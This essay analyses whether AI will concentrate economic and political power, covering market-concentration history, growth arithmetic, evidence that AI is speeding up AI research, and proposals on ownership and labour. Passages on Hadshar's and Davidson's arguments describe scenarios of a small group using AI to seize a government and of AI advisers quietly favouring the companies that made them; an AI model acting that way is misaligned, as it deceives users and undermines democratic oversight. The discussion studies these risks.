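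This is compatible with the finding that large firms gained ground in Europe too, because the two groups of researchers measured different things. Ma and colleagues show that the largest companies' share of the whole economy rose over most of a century, while the New York economists studied competition and profits in particular markets in recent decades. Technology may have made companies larger in most rich countries, while policy affected how much they could charge. If so, governments have more influence over the market power of AI companies than over their size.

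### More choice in each town

A rise in national concentration can even go together with more competition where people shop. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent shop. Nationally, each shop has 10% of sales and the index is 1,000, but in every town it is 10,000. A chain then opens a branch in each town and takes half of the business. The national index rises to:

50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750

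Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent shop, and a chain opens a store in every town and takes half the sales. National concentration rises, but in each town the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, falls from 10,000 to 5,000 because shoppers now have a choice. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found this pattern of rising national and falling local concentration in American data in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021). The local decline may not last. If the chain drives out the independent shops, each town is back to one shop, and the same company owns all ten. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo studied retail sales product by product and found that local concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration, so economists still disagree about which trend is typical.

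A small company can also have a lot of market power. Ma and colleagues mention a fairly small company that owns so many of the rented homes in one Chicago neighbourhood that it probably has more market power than most Walmart stores.

AI could spread competition in this way among the businesses that use it, for example by helping a chain of clinics enter towns with only one doctor. But the companies that develop AI models already sell them over the internet almost everywhere, so they have few local monopolies left to break. A national chain may also have more political influence than the shops it competes with, since a company with half of the country's sales is much more likely to find it worthwhile to pay for lobbying alone than a shop with 5%.

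### New names at the top

Kwon and colleagues' tables do not name companies, so they can't show whether the same ones stayed on top, but many did not. Of the 12 companies in the first Dow Jones Industrial Average in 1896, General Electric lasted longest, and it left the index in 2018. A company that expects to be overtaken has some reason to treat its customers well, and its owners cannot count on passing their influence to their children.

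Turnover is less helpful to people who deal with large companies in general. If a hundred new companies replaced the hundred largest every 20 years, the concentration figures would stay the same and workers would still look for jobs among a hundred large employers.

### Wider democracy, larger companies

In the late nineteenth century, economic and political power seemed to grow together. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that the transcontinental railways created modern lobbying and largely bought Congress. Prospect describes trusts that bribed politicians to ignore their monopolies. These accounts support the premise that dominance brings political power, though corruption was older than the railways and had other sources too.

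Over the following decades, American companies kept growing while democracy broadened. Voters gained the right to elect senators directly in 1913, women gained the vote nationwide in 1920, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 enforced the voting rights of Black citizens in the South. Union membership rose from about a tenth of non-farm workers in 1930 to about a third in the 1950s. These changes would have been unlikely if the concentration of production alone had determined who held power.

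The highest-earning 1% of Americans received about a fifth of all pre-tax income in the late 1920s and about a tenth in the 1970s, after which their share rose again. Corporate concentration increased both while their share was falling and while it was rising. Taxes, unions and wartime pay controls evidently had enough effect to reduce the top 1%'s share for half a century even as corporate concentration grew.

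This evidence contradicts the simple claim that large companies make a country less democratic. It does not show that large companies had no effect, because there is no comparable United States where companies stayed small. Reformers may also have succeeded partly because they restrained the trusts. Voting and union membership protected people who had no choice but to deal with large companies, without any increase in the number of competitors.

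### From three technologies to a fourth

Railways, electricity and computing all went from many suppliers to a few at some stage, which makes a similar shake-out among AI developers likely. Three cases are not many, however. A standard rule of thumb for such small samples, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance that something will happen again after happening *s* times out of *n* as:

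(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

Even that is generous, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent and typical. All three are American, and historians remember them partly because their dominant firms were so large. All three also had network effects, which AI models have only weakly. A railway line is worth more when it connects to other lines, and an operating system is worth more when other people write programs for it. Steam engines had no such effects, and many British firms built them after James Watt's patent expired in 1800. If AI models are more like steam engines than railways, more developers could survive.

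History is a better guide to how a shake-out would affect users. Customers of concentrated industries still gained enormously where the supplier charged a regulated price or had trouble entering the customers' own markets. Neither condition is secure in AI, as Kshirsagar points out, because no regulator caps the price of a model and several developers already compete with their customers. The record is therefore less reassuring for AI's users than the example of cheap electricity might suggest.

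The century-long rise in concentration is even less helpful for predicting whether AI will favour large companies throughout the economy, a question that Kwon and colleagues leave open in a summary of their study. That trend makes a sudden reversal unlikely, but it doesn't show how a new technology will affect concentration.

The political record is the hardest to apply to AI. Concentration did not stop Americans from gaining votes, unions and a larger share of income, but they gained these things when companies needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and military service. Anyone who forecasts that democracy will again withstand the power of large companies assumes that AI will leave companies and governments dependent enough on ordinary people.

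## The argument that AI could concentrate power more sharply than earlier technologies

Companies and governments have always needed large numbers of people to do their work, and those people could sometimes refuse. The argument against the four premises is that AI could end this need and concentrate power, however many firms compete at the start. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, makes this argument in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She thinks a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future, though she calls this far from guaranteed.

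### From replacing workers to bypassing governments

The argument begins with the claim that AI can replace many kinds of labour at once. The spinning jenny replaced hand spinning, but spinners could look for work that no machine could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei doubts that workers will have this option again. An AI model that can do a junior analyst's job in finance can probably do similar jobs in law and consulting.

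Amodei also expects AI to leave fewer gaps for people to fill, because developers look for the tasks their models do badly and train the next version on them, often within months. If a machine does only 99% of the work of making a widget, all the workers can keep their jobs by doing the remaining 1% for a hundred times as many widgets.

Nobody knows how soon this might happen. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116, so the forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded.

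If AI replaces that much labour, a small group will need fewer people's cooperation to carry out large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. When leaders depend on many employees, those employees can restrain them. Greg Brockman, for instance, dropped a planned political donation after OpenAI's staff objected. If AI had replaced most of those employees, he would have faced fewer objections.

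Hadshar next claims that AI can widen a company's lead by speeding up AI research. A better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it. She calls a very fast version of this process an "intelligence explosion". Computers have also helped engineers design better computer chips for decades, but specialist firms sold the design software to competing chipmakers, whereas an AI developer can keep its best model to itself.

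Finally, a company or group with enough wealth or capability could bypass the institutions meant to restrain it. Governments have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because citizens' work produces tax revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please those companies instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America that is rich and still holds elections, but where a few oligarchs decide its foreign policy and investments. AI advisers might also favour the companies that made them, which would make it harder for voters to notice the change. In the worst cases, a small group might use AI to seize control of a government directly.

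Automation could weaken workers even if many firms survived. Competition is most relevant to the claim about AI research, because rivals can limit a leader's power only if they stay close behind.

### Trillion-dollar fortunes

Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which peaked at about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI developers, chipmakers and application companies could together earn $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion, which would give some people fortunes well over $1 trillion. He worries that these people would control government policy while everyone else lost the influence that comes from being needed in the economy.

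This prediction depends heavily on the number of companies. A founder who owns 10% of a company has $1 trillion only if the company is worth $10 trillion, and a $30 trillion industry can include at most three companies that large. If thirty equal companies shared the industry, the same stake would be worth $100 billion. Thirty founders with $100 billion each could still spend far more on politics than most of their opponents, but they might back opposing sides, as AI investors did in the midterms.

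Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he is worried about. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him somewhat uncomfortable. A warning that includes his own company is more credible than one about a competitor. But one remedy in his essay, a ban on selling advanced chips to China's government, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

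### How a faster firm overtakes all the others

A firm that keeps growing faster than everyone else can start small and still end up with half of everything. Take a firm that produces 2% of world output and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It equals the rest of the world after *t* years, where:

2 × 2ᵗ = 98 × 1.03ᵗ

*t* = ln 49 / ln(2/1.03) ≈ 5.9 years

By then world output would have grown by an average of 15.5% a year, to about 2.3 times its starting size. That rate is within the 10% to 20% that Amodei thinks AI might make possible, so one firm's takeover of the world economy could look like a general boom for the first few years.

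No AI developer is close to that starting point. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, or about 0.06% of world GDP. It would need to double five more times to reach 2%. Even these percentages overstate Anthropic's share of the economy, because GDP counts only the value that each firm adds to what it buys from others.

The firm would also need customers. Once its output equalled that of the rest of the world, either everyone else would have to spend all their income on its products, or the firm and its owners would have to use much of the output themselves. The firm could use it to build more data centres, factories and robots, but its growth would then depend on how fast it could build them.

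Now consider ten equal rivals. If one doubles every year and the other nine grow by 50%, the leader passes half of their combined total when:

2ᵗ = 9 × 1.5ᵗ

*t* = ln 9 / ln(2/1.5) ≈ 7.6 years

With a hundred rivals, the 9 becomes 99, and the leader needs about 16 years. Neither market would count as highly concentrated at the start.

| Leader's yearly growth | Others' yearly growth | Years to pass half, ten firms | Years to pass half, a hundred firms |
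|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| 75% | 50% | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| 50% | 50% | never | never |

Reducing the leader's growth from 100% to 75% delays it almost as much as adding ninety rivals. Adding rivals gives governments more time to act, but it doesn't stop a leader that keeps growing faster than the others.

A temporary advantage does much less. If the leader among ten firms grows faster for two years and then at the same rate as the others, its share rises from 10% to 16.5% and stays there. The result is the same if its advantage fades by half each year. It then outgrows each rival by a factor of 4/3 in the first year, by the square root of 4/3 in the second, and so on, which can never add up to more than:

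(4/3)^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = (4/3)² = 16/9

A leader 16/9 the size of each of its nine rivals has 16.5% of the total. Anyone who argues that AI could concentrate power despite competition therefore has to explain why the gap would last.

### When size itself brings faster growth

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives a reason AI could concentrate power more sharply than earlier technologies. Rich countries can't quickly turn money into more workers. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson thinks growth could then keep accelerating, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed it up much.

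He illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If an economy starts at size *Y*₀ and *k* is a constant, its size after *t* years is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If *k* is 0.01, an economy of size 2 at first grows by 2% a year and an economy of size 1 by 1%. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years, and 51 times after 49 years. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice the size of the smaller. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so real growth would have to hit some limit before then.

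Trade weakens this argument, as Davidson points out. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so a bloc with 75% of world output could outgrow an isolated United States with 25%. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

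Rival AI developers could protect themselves in a similar way by sharing research with one another, if antitrust law allowed it. But a coalition can also exclude people. In Davidson's example, 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Davidson doubts that this fear would always prevent such coalitions, because a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the winners together.

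A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would have vastly more energy than all the others. This is the most speculative part of the argument. If every country claimed space resources in proportion to its wealth, the leader's share would not rise.

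### What one company would have to build

Davidson considers it unlikely, but "surprisingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. In his scenario, the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before its rivals caught up.

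The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company has bought $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. It needs that capital to double every month:

1 × 2⁹ = 512 trillion dollars

Davidson doesn't expect growth this fast. In the Forethought post, he estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would take 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. He later added that he had come to find the scenario more plausible, because the company might start building only after AI had already improved itself a great deal.

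Competition is a stronger check on power in this calculation than in the growth examples. A rival a year behind could end the monopoly long before the company owned half of the world's factories, so even one close competitor would make the plan very difficult. The scenario also requires the government to do nothing while a private company gains enough industrial capacity to threaten it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

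METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has produced the most detailed evidence that AI research is speeding up. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

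Both numbers are uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. This could mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors, or only that METR lacked the same internal data on them. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers of the public version have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

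Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls little weight, but even a correct figure of 12 could go with a doubling overall. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

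1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If *s* is 12 and *p* is 55%, the project goes about twice as fast. If AI then did its 55% instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast as without AI, because the other 45% would take as long as before. For the speed-up to keep growing, AI has to take over the slow parts of research or make them unnecessary.

So far AI has mainly taken over the programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, and by April a Claude model could make it about 52 times as fast.

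AI is less reliable at other parts of the job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

AI agents do worst when they have to decide what to investigate and how. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and stuck with approaches that were failing. The scientists who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both,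 with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the text, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used in the experiment. Still, a second run of one of the papers with a different company's model produced nearly all the same failures, so the weakness was not limited to one system.

Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could speed up a great deal while people still chose the research questions. METR's finding supports this, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled even though its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

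### Models that only their developers can use

A developer can use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined three Anthropic models that were better than any available to the public. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the public still could not use the July model, at least three months after its training ended.

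This is a lead over customers, and it does not show how far Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI or Google, which may also have unreleased models.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much such a lead could speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for adapting a trained model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task had an easily measured goal, and the advantage might be smaller in research without one.

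Outsiders also pay more for the models they can use. The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, which would come to about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its models, while a startup doing research the same way would have to pay the list price.

### Whether competitors can keep up

AI research tools widen a lead only if the leader gains more from them than its rivals do. Suppose the leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace and now works twice as fast. The table shows its lead a year later.

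| Follower's pace | Leader's lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | 6 | 3 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 12 | 8 months |
| The old pace | 18 | 18 months |

If both companies double their pace, the follower trails by less time. The leading developers seem to be speeding up together. OpenAI also reports rapid gains, and first place among public models changed hands several times in 2026. Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a joint statement, reproduced by Clark, that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This evidence suggests a contest between a few fast companies, which would leave slower ones far behind.

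Rivals can also copy what the leader does. Davidson's examples include DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing at the time of answering. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, though suppliers' contracts ban this.

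Companies know how valuable such hints are. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing the details of the company's speed-up could give others a "roadmap". He also argued that helping others go faster would make AI more dangerous. Keeping such details secret slows imitation, whatever the motive.

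The faster a leading firm progresses, the more it gains from each month of secrecy. If competitors need six months to discover and reproduce an idea, they fall behind by six months of progress at the old pace, or by five years' worth if the leader works ten times as fast. They can avoid this only if AI also speeds up their copying, for instance by working out a method from a few published results.

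Employees who change jobs have long carried ideas between companies. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley benefited from California's refusal to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI. But people who leave can't take the data centre or the best model with them. If AI does more of the research, departing employees may also know less about how the models work, so automation could weaken one of the main ways rivals have caught up.

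### Limits that research cannot quickly remove

A leading firm also needs chips and electricity, and it can't increase its supply of these as quickly as it can improve software. Anthropic lists chip production and grid expansion among the things that might slow AI progress. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, according to Infobae, but had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its understanding of the obstacles several times during the study.

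Chip shortages would slow the leader's growth but might not help its rivals. A company whose better methods get twice as much useful work out of each chip can afford to pay more for chips than its competitors. If supply is fixed, every chip it buys leaves one fewer for them. Davidson suggests that a company with a temporary research lead could make it last by outbidding its rivals like this.

The wide distribution of factories and raw materials is a stronger reason to expect power to remain spread out. In the Forethought post, Davidson imagines American AI systems directing German workers in German factories as they build advanced robots. The leader in AI has more intelligence to offer than anyone else, but most of the world's workers and machines are elsewhere, so it earns the most by trading for access to them. The robots end up in Germany, where they can build more robots and other companies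 can take them apart to see how they work.

The number of AI companies affects who gets the gains from AI. Suppose AI would add $100 million a year to what a factory earns and would cost $10 million to provide. A company with no competitor could charge almost $100 million. If two companies offer the same service and compete on price, the charge falls towards $10 million and the factory owner keeps most of the gain. The AI company may still be improving its models faster than anyone else, but it isn't getting rich fast enough to buy the factories.

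Customers seem to have usually received most of the benefit of past innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. If one AI firm kept a lasting lead in capability, this protection would weaken, since no competitor could offer buyers an equally good service.

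### Why organisations may set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect this to take longer. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to make such testing faster, so they don't treat the delay as fixed or always desirable.

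They also take the automation of AI research seriously. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved quickly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes the experiment with the two rejected papers, to which Kapoor and Narayanan contributed. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for any one company to use a capability that nobody else had.

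Their argument is strongest against the example of a firm growing from 2% of world output. That firm could double its sales every year only if hospitals, banks and governments changed how they work just as quickly. If those institutions changed more slowly, its rivals would have more time to catch up before it became rich enough to bypass anyone.

The objection that adoption is slow is weaker against the claim about research. An AI developer can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and could get far ahead while its customers were still adopting the previous version. Amodei also thinks that slow companies may lose their business to startups that use AI from the beginning. He expects slow adoption to delay the outcome but not change it.

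### Reasons power may stay spread out

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar lists several ways her argument might be wrong. AI might reach a limit in important abilities such as research or persuasion. The feedback from better AI to faster research might be weak, so that nobody gains a large lead. METR's findings make very weak feedback less likely at Anthropic, but they can't show whether the next doubling in pace will be easier or harder than the first.

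She also mentions that developers might rely less on expensive training and more on letting models work longer on each question. More companies could then afford to compete at the frontier, since they could pay for computing as customers used it. That would make the second premise, that AI can sustain several independent rivals, more plausible than the rising cost of training suggests.

Distrust of AI could restrain its owners too. If companies and governments can't be sure that AI systems will follow instructions, they may use the systems less, and anyone who wants to gain power with AI has to worry that it will act against them. This protection would disappear if researchers made AI reliably obedient, which they have other good reasons to do.

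Hadshar's most important reason for hope is that nearly everyone would lose if one group took control, including most people who are powerful today. Voters, journalists, politicians and rival billionaires therefore all have an interest in preventing it. The American government has refused to exempt AI developers from antitrust law, which shows that officials can still turn down the industry's most valuable companies.

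These people need time to understand what is happening and act on it. In the example with ten rivals, Americans would vote in at least three congressional elections before the leader passed half of the total. If faster AI research let a company gain the same lead in a year, Americans might not vote in any congressional elections during that time.

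## Whether competition between firms protects people who do not own them

Many rival firms could survive, and startups could spread AI widely, without giving most people any power. Whether most people gain power depends on the fourth premise, that spreading power among firms also spreads it among people. A thought experiment separates this premise from the others.

### A thousand firms and a hundred owners

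Suppose that a thousand fully automated firms make everything that a country of ten million people buys. The firms are equal in size and compete so fiercely that prices barely exceed costs. A hundred people own them, ten firms each, and no firm needs anyone else's work. The HHI is:

1,000 × 0.1² = 10

If each owner's ten firms count as one, the index is still only 100 × 1² = 100. It measures how the owners divide the market among themselves and does not count the other 9,999,900 people. The table shows what these people can refuse to do and who would mind if they refused.

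| What a person without shares refuses to do | Who loses today | Who loses in the thousand-firm economy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from a particular firm | The firm | The firm, if the person has money |
| Work | The employer, and the government that taxes the wages | Nobody |
| Serve in the army or police | The government | Nobody, if machines do these jobs too |
| Vote for a politician again | The politician | The politician, if elections still count |

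Customers can still go to another firm, which is the protection Friedman relied on, but that does little for someone with no income. Suppose automation cuts the cost of a decent life from $20,000 a year to $1,000. Competition pushes the price down to $1,000 and no further, because a firm that sells below cost goes bankrupt, so a person with no money still can't afford it.

Competition also makes it harder for a firm to be generous. If a product costs $98 to make and sells for $100, a firm that keeps unneeded staff at a cost of $5 per product loses $3 on each sale. A monopolist charging $140 could afford to keep them. The hundred owners could still give away money from their own incomes, but everyone else would live on gifts that the owners could stop.

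### How competition could make people unnecessary

The example assumes that nobody needs most people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could bring this about without anyone intending it or any AI system disobeying its owner. A company that requires human approval for its decisions will be slower than one that lets AI choose suppliers and investments, so it may lose customers and investors. People and employers stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over. Governments face similar pressure, since a country that relies on human soldiers and officials could fall behind one that doesn't.

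People influence companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hadshar, stress that these institutions have also needed people's work, and think this need may matter even more than deliberate influence. Without it, people could keep their formal rights while companies and governments lost much of their reason to respect those rights.

The paper's remedies include compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that speak for individual people. They do not include more rival firms, which makes sense because the paper describes rivalry as one of the things that pushes people out. The paper acknowledges that a country that adopted such rules alone might fall behind, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

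The hundred owners might not be safe either. If companies do better when their owners don't interfere with AI, owners who do interfere will lose ground to the others. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument gives a good reason to expect pressure towards automation, but is less convincing about how far that pressure will go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments can also change what competition rewards. A firm that shortened its working day alone might have lost business, but a law that applied to all its domestic rivals removed most of that disadvantage. Foreign rivals are harder to regulate, which is why Kulveit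 and colleagues put so much weight on international agreement.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, share Hadshar's concern that governments could neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need. They compare such governments with oil-funded states, whose revenue doesn't depend on how productive their citizens are. Poverty and bad government often follow, which economists call the "resource curse", and Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

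Oil states differ widely, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

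The number of oil companies does not explain these differences. Equinor, which is two-thirds state-owned, dominates Norway's industry. Norwegians benefited because they could vote out the people who controlled the money.

The comparison with oil could understate or overstate the danger from AI. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so full automation could make a government less dependent on its citizens than oil ever has. Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. On the other hand, anyone with a computer can try to start a business with AI, whereas few people can start one with crude oil.

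Drago and Laine therefore want to decentralise AI among people more than among firms. They favour tools that help workers instead of replacing them, models that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge, and eventually an agent for each person that follows their wishes and earns them an income. They argue that personal computers similarly gave individuals a technology that had mainly helped large organisations. More AI companies would help if they made such AI tools, but Drago and Laine also expect competition to push employers into replacing their staff, starting with the most junior.

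They accept that this decentralisation will not protect people indefinitely, because AI may eventually outperform even people with good tools. They hope the decentralisation will give a wide range of people time to acquire skills, wealth and businesses of their own. They also want stronger democratic institutions and a ban on AI systems owning assets.

### Why ownership would decide income

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers who would receive the income once machines could do all the work. Until now, capital and labour have mostly been complements. Extra hammers are of little use without more hands to hold them, so when rich people accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. If robots can hold the hammers, this check on inequality disappears, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

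Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. If income depended on ownership alone, its distribution would come to resemble that of wealth. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

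The gap could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns. Suppose one family earns 10% a year on its wealth and saves four-fifths of that income, while another earns 6% and saves one-fifth. Their wealth grows by 8% and 1.2% a year. If the richer family starts with 100 times as much, after 30 years it has this many times as much:

100 × (1.08/1.012)³⁰ ≈ 700

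Competition between firms affects this calculation only if it changes who owns the firms or what they earn. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital but AI entrepreneurs still compete, try out new products and respond to local prices. Such an economy could use scattered knowledge much as Hayek wanted, even though it had only one owner.

### Whether work will lose its value

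Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on machines being able to replace people in almost all work. If some important goods still needed human work, AI would make everything else cheap and people would spend more of their money on the goods that needed people. Labour's share of income could then rise. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive if AI did everything.

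The example of farming is encouraging, but it does not resolve Amodei's doubt that workers will again find jobs that machines cannot do. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) adds that the debate mixes several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a "tail risk", an improbable but very harmful outcome.

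Labour's share of American output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), so the fall began long before modern AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

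Tariffs also distort the recent figures. Customs duties count as part of the value of output, but neither workers nor owners receive them. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes such taxes and finds no fall in labor's share between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. On his measure, it had already dropped from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022.

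His figures stop just before the latest decline. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the official share fell by about one percentage point over the next two quarters. That is a fast drop, but two quarters are too few to show that AI caused it. Workers are also not getting poorer on average. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that over the year, hourly pay rose 1.0% more than consumer prices, while output per hour rose 2.1%. So workers are getting a smaller share of a growing total, which is still very far from the thousand-firm economy, where they get nothing.

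### Cheap goods and tools of one's own

Cheap AI might let people do without wages or employers. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* accepts that AI controlled by a few people could undermine human rights, and proposes making it available to everyone. Universal access would give people a real alternative to buying from large companies, but it might not give them an income.

Suppose an AI agent can do a bookkeeper's work for $2 an hour in computing costs. If only one person has such an agent, she can charge nearly as much as a human bookkeeper, perhaps $40 an hour. If everyone has one, competition pushes the price down to $2. She can still do her own accounts very cheaply, but she can no longer make a living doing other people's. The income goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips or energy.

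People who produce information have the same problem. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition drives the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. The paper proposes that journalists, researchers and others bargain collectively with AI companies, much as Galbraith's steelworkers did with the mills. Governments might first have to clarify or change antitrust law, which generally forbids competing sellers from agreeing on terms. Collective bargaining would stop working if AI companies no longer needed new information from people.

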